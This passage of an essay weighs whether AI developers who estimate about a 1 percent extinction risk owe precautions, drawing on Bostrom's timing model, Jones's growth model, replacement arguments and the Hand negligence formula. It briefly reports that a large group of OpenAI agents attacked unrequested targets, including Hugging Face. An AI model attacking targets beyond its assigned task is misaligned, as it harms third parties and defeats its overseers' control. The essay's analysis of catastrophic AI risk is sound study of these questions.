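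The alternative is to apply the threshold to everyone at once. According to Lundgren and Stefánsson, the regulator would then have to consider the whole population over the long run, and other chemicals that people might introduce later. They think no ordinary decision maker could do this, so the threshold no longer saves her any work. The risk researchers Aven and Seif disagree and defend the threshold as a "useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). That seems fair for a regulator with thousands of chemicals to check and no time to study them all.

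It helps an AI developer much less, because she has already made the global estimate that Lundgren and Stefánsson consider so difficult. Her 1 percent covers everybody's work on AI. Defenders of thresholds can reply to the division example by applying the threshold to this whole pattern of conduct, but then the risk is a hundred times too large for her to ignore.

Petra Kosonen defends a similar answer. The summary of her paper describes an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with a one in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Anyone who applied Buffon's threshold to each interceptor would launch none of them, although launching them all would have a more than 99 percent chance of success. Kosonen thinks people should consider whether the group as a whole has a substantial chance of making a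 difference.

A reader's comment beneath the summary raises a good objection. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences should compare the options she has. If she controls one interceptor, she can launch one or none. She can't launch 100,000, so the probability that 100,000 would succeed shouldn't affect her choice unless she accepts some further principle, such as following the rule that would work best if everyone followed it.

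She could avoid this difficulty by applying the threshold to the total probability of extinction from all causes. If one engineer lowers that probability from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent, both figures are far above the threshold, so the difference counts. But much smaller changes to a 1 percent risk would also count, and many people adopt a threshold because they don't want to be moved by such changes.

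Lundgren and Stefánsson raise another objection, which applies even to a single decision. It resembles Barrington's point that people who ignore a risk have no reason to reduce it further. Suppose a town must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, someone who ignores it has to call the paints equally good, even though the safer one is at least as good whatever happens and better if such a child comes to play. Defenders of ignoring small risks could let those risks break ties, but that would settle the choice of paint only if the safer one cost no more.

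In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) defends a threshold based on how abnormal an outcome would be, rather than how probable it is. This could help when a risk is divided, because splitting it into a thousand parts lowers the probability of each part without necessarily making any of them more abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that the problem with the paint remains. For AI, it is also unclear what would count as normal for systems that nobody has built yet.

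### How risk builds up over releases

Companies usually decide about one model at a time, which divides the risk in another way. Häggström warns against applying a limit proposed for AI development as a whole, such as 2 percent, to each release. If 2 percent is acceptable for one GPT model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

If each release carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases that chance is 49.3 percent, so extinction is more likely than survival. At 1 percent per release, the chance of survival falls below one half after 69 releases, and at 0.1 percent, after 693.

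Setting a separate limit for each company doesn't limit the combined risk. Suppose five companies each make seven releases, and each release has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company adds a risk of about 13 percent, but humanity faces a risk of about 51 percent from all 35 releases. To hold the combined risk at 2 percent, the companies would have to keep the risk of each release below about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

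The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each new release is as dangerous as the last, even after humanity has survived all the earlier ones. Perhaps there is a 2 percent chance that the usual way of training AI has a fatal flaw, which the first powerful model would reveal. If that model were harmless, the next 34 would add little risk. But each generation is more capable than the one before, and surviving a system that couldn't take over the world is weak evidence that we would survive one that could. A company that relies on its good record should be able to explain why that record applies to the new model.

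### "If we stop, a rival will do it"

Many people in AI companies have a different reason for thinking their own conduct matters little. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes the dilemma of safety researchers he knows. They expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop, but they may take part in an enormous harm if they continue.

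An engineer who stops her work lowers the risk by the full amount she was adding only if nobody takes over her work. The table uses the example of the engineer who adds one in a million to the probability of extinction.

| What she does | Risk added by whoever does the job | Expected lives saved, compared with carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Quits, and nobody replaces her | 0 | 8,000 |
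| Quits, and an equally careful person replaces her | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Quits, and a less careful person replaces her | 1.2 in a million | −1,600 |
| Stays and halves the risk from her own work | 0.5 in a million | 4,000 |

Replacement can therefore remove the whole benefit of quitting, or turn it into a loss. It doesn't change the last row, because a rival won't make his system more dangerous just because she has made hers safer. So even if she can justify keeping her job by saying that someone else would do it, she can't justify skipping a test that way.

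Some precautions fall between these two cases. If a company delays a model for six months, its customers may move to a competitor that tests less, so the replacement argument applies to the delay for much the same reason as to quitting. The argument has little force against precautions that leave the company's market position almost unchanged, such as better monitoring or incident reporting.

### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

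Parfit agrees that people should take account of what others will do. In one of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If four others are ready to do this, a fifth rescuer should save ten people elsewhere, because the miners will survive without her.

However, Parfit holds that a harmful act can be wrong even when someone else would have done the same harm. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. He argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Two AI companies would be in the same position if each built a system capable of killing everyone and pointed to the other as its excuse.

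Another of Parfit's examples is more favorable to a careful developer. X has tricked a man into drinking poison, which will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only in a way that will also kill the poisoned man, immediately and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should save the third person, because the poisoned man is no worse off and somebody else lives. He considers X the real murderer, since the man would not have died if X had acted differently.

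A company that joins the race to make the race safer hopes to be in Y's position. The comparison works if the danger comes from reckless rivals and the company's own systems are safe. If its own systems could also cause the catastrophe, the company is more like one of the two people with guns.

Recent incidents make it hard for any company to claim that its systems are safe. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Benton thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic hasn't had an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

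### Can a careful company lower the total risk?

Amodei makes the strongest case that one developer can lower the overall risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says Anthropic could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

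He also describes how competition for staff can spread good practice. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the policy. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

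The size of these effects determines whether the total risk falls. Suppose the other companies' systems carry a 1 percent risk, and a careful company's example lowers that to 0.9 percent. If its own systems add 0.05 percentage points and the faster race adds 0.03, the total is 0.98 percent, and the company has saved 1.6 million lives in expectation. If the faster race adds 0.08 points instead, the total is 1.03 percent, and the world would have been safer without the company. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a small error in one can change whether the company appears to raise or lower the total risk.

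In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects that if Anthropic tries to use its lead to pause for safety research, the lead will be less than a month.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to create modern AI, says that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the arguments that the United States must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He admits there are real reasons to stay at these companies, above all insiders' access to information and resources.

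Bengio also explains why a developer should distrust her own judgment. For years he played down colleagues' arguments that AI was unsafe, and he now says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. An engineer with a well-paid, absorbing job has the same motive to conclude that her presence makes the world safer. Bengio has an interest too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and his letter invites readers to join such efforts.

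His advice is easier to accept for people who make AI more capable than for people who make it safer. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may lose a precaution. Her departure lowers the risk only if her work was mainly helping the company move faster, or if she can do more good elsewhere. Benton left to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, so he is still working on the problem. Bengio also addresses everyone at once, which weakens the replacement argument. A company can replace one researcher fairly easily, but would struggle if half left in the same month.

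### Promises to stop together

Parfit describes situations in which each side does the best it can, given what the other does, but both get a worse result than they could have had. Suppose two AI companies would do best if both slowed down, less well if both raced, and worst if only one slowed down. While both are racing, each can correctly say that slowing down alone would make things worse. Parfit says each should also ask whether it belongs to a group that could do better together, and whether it could persuade the others.

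A company can make a promise that takes effect only if its rivals make the same promise. The replacement argument is no reason to refuse, because the company would have to stop only if its rivals stopped too. Parfit notes that unanimous agreements are hard to reach in large groups, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. They would still need a way to check on one another, and Benton warns that agreeing to hold back together might currently break antitrust law.

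Amodei supports coordination on the pace of AI development, though he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland therefore accepts a version of the replacement argument, but only after a serious attempt to get everyone to stop has failed.

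## Benefits of AI and the cost of delay

Even if every country kept to a worldwide pause, some people whom advanced AI could have saved would die before it arrived. So far, most of the costs weighed under premise 3 have been financial. If AI could cure cancer and slow ageing, the harm from a year's delay might outweigh the expense of any safety budget.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which people who want to stop development sometimes use. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Bostrom argues that refusing is also dangerous for humanity, because about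 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

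(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than the 40 years people would have without AI. If AI gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent. A 1 percent risk is far below all these limits, so a developer who estimates the risk at that level would find launching better than never launching as long as AI would add at least about five months to the average life.

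Few people who ask for precautions want to give up advanced AI forever. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation still expects the surgeon to wash his hands, and she may want to wait a month for a better surgeon. Whether to delay AI, like whether to delay the operation, depends on how quickly it is getting safer and how much harm people would suffer while they wait.

### Why a low risk favors launching at once

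Bostrom's second model compares launching AI sooner with waiting to make it safer. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year before launch, and 1 in 1,400 each year after a successful launch. Each year of safety research before launch reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage. Waiting therefore lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but more people die before they can benefit from AI.

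If the risk today is *p*, safety research shrinks it at a continuous rate *r*, and the two death rates are *m*₀ and *m*₁, the launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table shows the best delay for several cases, calculated from this formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
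|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is finished after a short delay.

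At a 1 percent risk, waiting is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the risk by more than about 91 percent a year. This is because, in the model, 2.5 percent of people die during a year's delay, while removing the risk completely would save only 1 percent.

However, the model overstates how many people die in the near future. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die several decades from now. With the actual death rate and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile if safety research cuts the risk by at least about 50 percent a year.

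That is still very fast, so the correction doesn't justify long delays. A 1 percent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as die of ordinary causes in 470 days. If superintelligence would end nearly all of those ordinary deaths, a developer who counts only people alive today shouldn't accept a delay much longer than 470 days, even if the delay made the system perfectly safe.

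Bostrom also tried several other assumptions. Discounting future years of life generally favors a later launch, unless life after AI would be much better than life now, in which case it favors an earlier one. He then counted each extra year of life for less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. This makes the best delays somewhat longer but doesn't change the overall pattern.

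### Whose benefits the model counts

The paper considers only what is good for people who are already alive. Bostrom leaves future generations' interests for later work and acknowledges that his 2003 paper found very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". If pressed for a practical summary, he would recommend developing the technology quickly and then being prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

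In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He worries that politicians and AI executives will take the conclusion literally, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moval view implies. This complaint about how people might use the paper doesn't show that the calculation is wrong, but it is a good reason to check how much the result changes when the calculation gives future people some weight.

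Suppose a developer puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent and assumes that a short delay wouldn't make extinction from other causes more likely. The table shows how fast safety research would have to reduce the AI risk for waiting to be worthwhile, depending on how much she values humanity's future relative to the long lives that people alive today could gain.

| Deaths while waiting | Future people don't count | Future worth as much as today's people | Future worth ten times as much |
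|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2.5% a year | 91% a year | 70% a year | 20% a year |
| Actual 0.8% a year | 50% a year | 29% a year | 6% a year |

A tenfold weight on the future is tiny compared with the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's earlier work, but it turns a nearly impossible requirement into a fairly modest one. The case for launching at once therefore depends on giving the future very little weight. Precautions that require little sacrifice can be justified without counting future generations, but for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, a long delay probably can't.

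Häggström's other main objection is that people alive now would not accept the gamble. He thinks an average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent and think the question was mad. Many people also care what happens to humanity after their own deaths, which a count of their remaining years leaves out. Häggström cites no survey, and some people would surely take a 1 percent risk for a thousand healthy years, but Bostrom has no evidence that most people would. Häggström concludes that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which is a separate moral requirement.

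Delay would also help some people and harm others, which an average doesn't show. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to have the most reason to want an early launch of superintelligence. On his assumptions, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that he expects superintelligence to bring. Waiting a year adds almost nothing to her risk of death, so she should welcome the delay if it noticeably lowers even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. A man with a 10 percent chance of dying this year would lose far more by waiting than he could gain from a safer launch. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner. He allows that old people may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly balances this.

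Critics of the paper doubt that everyone would receive the longer life. The treatments might be too expensive for most people, or the few people who controlled a superintelligent system might use it to dominate everyone else. One critic also points out a strange consequence of Bostrom's footnote that *x* could stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch, rather than the chance that everybody does. On that reading, killing 96 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 4 percent could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, since the average rises from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would accept this, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters.

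Other critics argue that less dangerous AI, or ordinary medical research, might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make longer delays worthwhile. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer system, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if advanced AI is still several decades away. He doesn't estimate how likely it is, so the argument for haste is incomplete.

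### Economic growth against extinction

Besides longer life, people expect AI to bring faster economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for that growth. It assumes that AI would make people's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but with a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use.

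In the model, a year of life is worth about six years' consumption to an average American. Running the AI for another year means an expected loss of 1 percent of that, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, but brings 10 percent growth, so it is worth continuing at first. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain and society should switch the AI off.

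How soon this happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1, doubling people's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the last, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1, society should not start in either case.

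Jones also considered a risk that people take only once, when they first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Benefit of AI | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% annual growth, and AI halves the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would only slightly raise the risk people should accept, because they soon run out of things they badly want to buy. Better health makes a much larger difference, since extra years of life directly offset the years people risk losing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise concludes that a social planner with a risk-aversion coefficient above 1 should tolerate very little extinction risk, no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow.

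A developer who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent falls below every limit in the table, though sometimes only slightly. When Jones gave more weight to the future and assumed no health gains, the limit for infinite consumption with a coefficient of 3 fell to 0.9 percent, just below her estimate. But these limits concern only whether to use AI at all. Jones notes that he left out safety investment, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying such a test. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and his corrected results show that pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

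In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says his "Faust parameter" might be as high as 2 percent. This is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook it for a forecast. He separately put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent, but he thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He therefore favored proceeding "with extreme caution". That forecast is now old, and in a later post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson writes that its authors saw further ahead than he did and that the least he can do is update.

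Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2 percent risk of extinction in exchange for answers is no reason to refuse a lower risk. If a month of extra testing would halve the risk and still give him the same answers, he would presumably wait. The Faust parameter is also only his own preference, and a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who may care much less about the answers.

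### Risk aversion

All these calculations weight each outcome by its probability, but many philosophers think a reasonable person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Lara Buchak developed the leading theory of this kind, which Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* using the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve, Sheila is sure to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 species, and Sheila enjoys her hundredth new species as much as her first. Even so, it seems sensible for her to choose the 49.

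Buchak's theory allows this. Sheila starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, but she multiplies the improvement by an adjusted probability *R*(*p*) instead of *p*. If *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, an even chance counts as 0.35 rather than 0.5. The gamble is then worth about 35 certain species to her, so she takes the 49. Sheila values each bird equally but dislikes a gamble that could leave her with nothing, which is different from thinking that extra birds or extra years matter less and less.

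With this amount of risk aversion, the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's simplest model falls from 97 to about 91 percent. If AI would give people only 60 more years, that limit falls from 33 to about 24 percent. Neither change would alter the decision of a developer who estimates the risk at 1 percent and has to choose between launching and never launching.

Risk aversion matters more when the developer is deciding how long to wait. Jones observes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse. If she applies Buchak's theory to humanity as a whole, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of about 1.5 percent of people, or 120 million. About that many people die of ordinary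 causes in 700 days, so the longest delay she should accept to remove the risk completely rises from about 15 months to 23.

A decision-maker may also be wrong to rely on her own taste for risk when the danger falls on other people. Pettigrew imagines a climber roped to seven others she is leading up a mountain. If she falls on the next stretch, all eight will be badly hurt. She knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, but she has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak goes further, holding that someone who chooses for a person whose attitude to risk she doesn't know should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds that too strict, because he thinks a government is allowed to build nuclear power stations even though a reasonable person could be cautious enough to oppose them. He would give cautious people's preferences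 extra weight without letting them veto a decision.

Pettigrew shows that all this can weaken the case for preventing extinction. He compares donating to a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely with donating to one that works for a quiet, painless end to humanity. If humanity survives, it might have a billion years of happiness, or a billion years of misery, for instance because a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. In his example, the happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable one is a hundred times less likely, so preventing extinction has by far the higher expected value.

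With *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, however, the happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, so the miserable future counts nearly five times as much despite being much less likely. Anyone who wants to avoid the worst possible outcome should then prefer extinction, which rules that outcome out. Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude. Many readers will think the result reveals a flaw in adding up happiness over billions of years, or in this way of handling risk.

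A developer can avoid the result by counting only people alive today, for whom extinction is close to the worst that could happen. Pettigrew also assumes that preventing extinction makes happy and miserable futures more likely in the same proportion. Some AI precautions might raise the chance of happy futures more than that of miserable ones. For example, preventing a small group from seizing control of a superintelligent system could also make the oligarchy he describes less likely.

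### Precautions that hardly delay anything

Bostrom's argument applies mainly to precautions that postpone the benefits of AI. It is much weaker against testing, monitoring and safety research, which a company can often carry out while development continues. These precautions require money and skilled people, some of whom might otherwise have made AI arrive sooner, but hiring more safety researchers does not delay a cure by years.

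Even a short delay for testing can save more lives than it loses. If 170,000 people die each day whom AI could have saved, a week's delay loses about 1.2 million lives. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, the expected lives saved match that loss if the delay removes about 1.5 percent of the risk. A month's delay would have to remove about 6.5 percent. A delay that achieves nothing else would struggle to reduce the risk that much, but a week of well-chosen tests on a new kind of system might easily do enough.

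Bostrom himself finds in one model that testing improves the expected outcome in all the scenarios he tries, sometimes by making an earlier launch possible. People in the model don't know whether a new system's risk of causing catastrophe is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. Very dangerous systems therefore fail repeatedly, while fairly safe ones mostly pass. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and to keep working after bad ones. Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

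Safety research can also bring the benefits of AI sooner. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and a 19 percent risk remains at launch. If more research made the risk fall by 50 percent a year, the best delay would be 3.9 years and the remaining risk 3.4 percent. Someone who is impatient for AI to cure diseases but thinks the danger is substantial therefore has a strong reason to support safety research. If the risk started at 1 percent, she would launch immediately at either rate, and the research would be worthwhile only if it could reduce the risk without delaying the launch.

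Bostrom is open to some pauses. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after a powerful system first exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities to help them. A pause of a few months then could achieve more than several years of waiting beforehand. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up some of its lead this way, because the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but he fears that a government ban could push the work into military programmes or become permanent.

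Premise 3 is therefore strongest for precautions that add little delay and for short pauses when researchers can learn the most. A developer who puts the risk at 1 percent can't use Bostrom's argument to refuse either, but she can use it against a pause of several years if she expects AI to save lives on the scale he describes and gives little weight to future generations.

### Two ways to arrive at 1 percent

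Two people can agree that the chance of AI catastrophe is 1 percent for very different reasons. A *doubter* thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that anyone will build extremely powerful AI, but a 50 percent chance that such a system would kill everyone. An *optimist* is certain that somebody will build it and thinks it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Of the two premises that Cappelen and colleagues use, the doubter mainly questions the one that AI will become extremely powerful, and the optimist questions the one that such AI would destroy us.

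| | Doubter | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds powerful AI | 98% | 0% |
| Powerful AI brings great benefits | 1% | 99% |
| Powerful AI kills everyone | 1% | 1% |

The optimist and the doubter both expect 80 million deaths, but only the optimist can weigh vast, nearly certain benefits against them. The doubter thinks the benefits are no more likely than the catastrophe. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten our survival in the same circumstances where it could make us enormously richer. A doubter who says both that AI is overrated and that its benefits justify the risk is relying on benefits she doesn't expect.

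The difference becomes much larger if somebody builds powerful AI. The optimist's credence in catastrophe stays at 1 percent, while the doubter's jumps to 50. On Bostrom's assumption of 1,400-year lives, the doubter should still prefer launching at some point to never launching, but she should wait 3.9 years if safety research halves the risk each year. If AI would give people only 60 years instead of 40, she shouldn't launch at a 50 percent risk. The optimist should launch immediately in both cases.

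The doubter therefore has a strong reason to commit now to precautions that begin only if powerful AI arrives. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would start on that condition and remove a tenth of the risk. The doubter and the optimist both expect it to save eight million lives. The optimist is sure the $100 billion will be spent, but the doubter thinks there is only a 2 percent chance of that, so she puts the expected cost at $2 billion.

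A skeptic should make the commitment before she knows whether she was wrong about AI. Once a powerful system exists, its owners will have a great deal of money at stake, and it may be too late to agree on what counts as powerful or to design the tests. Some of this work therefore has to be done beforehand, and she will have to pay for it even if powerful AI never arrives.

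## Duties of care to the people exposed

Premise 4 holds that developers owe precautions to the people they put at risk, which is more than a general duty to do good. A rich person who ignores a charity that saves lives cheaply may be ungenerous, but she hasn't endangered the people it would have saved.

### The taxi driver and the bridge

In Häggström's example, a taxi driver asks his passengers whether to jump a rising canal bridge. Häggström expects that no sane passenger would accept a 1 percent risk of death to save five minutes.

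Suppose the driver makes the jump without asking, the taxi lands safely, and everyone gets home five minutes early. The passengers would still have good reason to be furious, even though he didn't injure them and there was only a 1 percent chance that he would. If he wronged them, he did so by putting them at risk, which is the kind of wrong premise 4 requires.

Häggström sees three differences between this driver and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, when Altman decides whether to release a new model. The driver knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. The stakes are also much larger with AI, both in the good it might do and in the number of lives at risk. And the driver asks his passengers first, while Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people he may be endangering. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the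 driver's.

Suppose a taxi driver takes a 1 percent risk of killing his passenger to save him five minutes, without asking him. The only clear similarity to AI is that the people at risk have not given permission. An unreliable estimate of AI's risk may be too high as well as too low. The benefits may also differ greatly. A 1 percent chance of death shortens the life expectancy of a passenger with 40 years left by about five months, roughly 42,000 times the five minutes he would save. AI could give people far more than five months if it lengthens lives as much as its supporters hope, which weakens the comparison.

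Suppose one passenger is bleeding heavily and the hospital is on the other side of the canal. The driver may now be right to jump it. He should still tell everyone to fasten their seat belts first. A large enough benefit can justify taking a risk, but it doesn't excuse him from taking easy steps to reduce the risk.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Courts have long decided how much care people owe to those they endanger. Someone who injures another person by failing to take reasonable care is negligent and usually has to pay for the damage. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*.

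In January 1944, several barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later.

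Hand had to decide whether the owner was at fault for this absence. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the size of the loss if it does (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who skips the precautions is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

Suppose an attendant for a barge costs $200 a day, and the barge would do $50,000 of damage if it broke loose. If a storm creates a 1 percent chance of that happening that day, the expected loss is $500 and the owner has to provide an attendant. In calm weather, when the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $50 and the owner may leave the barge unattended.

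Hand put no figures into his own formula. He pointed to the short January days and the crowded wartime harbor, and concluded that the barge owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. A court can therefore apply the test without an agreed probability, though this will be harder when the danger is as unfamiliar as AI.

Hand's formula also applies to a precaution that removes only part of a risk. Suppose a round of tests costs a developer $100 million, including the delay, and removes one ten-thousandth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 1 percent, the tests save 8,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, this is worth $80 billion, so skipping the tests would be plainly negligent under the formula. They are worth their cost whenever the risk is above one in 80,000. If the risk is one in a million, they save less than one life in expectation, and the formula doesn't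 require them.

The developer also can't excuse herself just by showing that her competitors skip the same tests. Hand cites an 1843 case where a judge held a schooner liable after it broke adrift in a gale with nobody aboard, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbor. Hand was less strict about barges at night, when he thought custom might settle whether an attendant had to stay aboard.

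Negligence law encourages care mainly by making careless people pay damages afterwards. After human extinction, there would be no victims to sue, no company to pay and no court to hear the case. Hand's formula can still describe the care a developer owes, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer little reason to take it.

The formula also does not account for who saves the money and who runs the risk. If skipping the tests would save the developer $90 billion instead of $100 million, the formula would permit it, because her savings would exceed the $80 billion of expected harm to everyone else. Many people think those put at risk would still have grounds to complain.

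### A right not to be put at risk

One explanation for their complaint is that people have a right not to be killed, and therefore a right not to be exposed to a risk of death without their permission. Taken strictly, this would forbid advanced AI with a 1 percent risk of causing extinction, but it would also forbid driving to work, since any driver might kill a pedestrian.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a philosopher best known for defending strong individual rights, asks how likely an action must be to violate someone's right before taking that risk is itself a violation. He finds no obvious place to draw the line, but suggests that it might be lower for worse harms. He also considers letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they injure.

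A developer cannot compensate people after extinction. It could in principle pay them beforehand, but by Jones's figures it would owe each American $100,000 for a 1 percent risk of death, or $33 trillion for the whole country. No company could afford that, and most of the people at risk live outside the United States.

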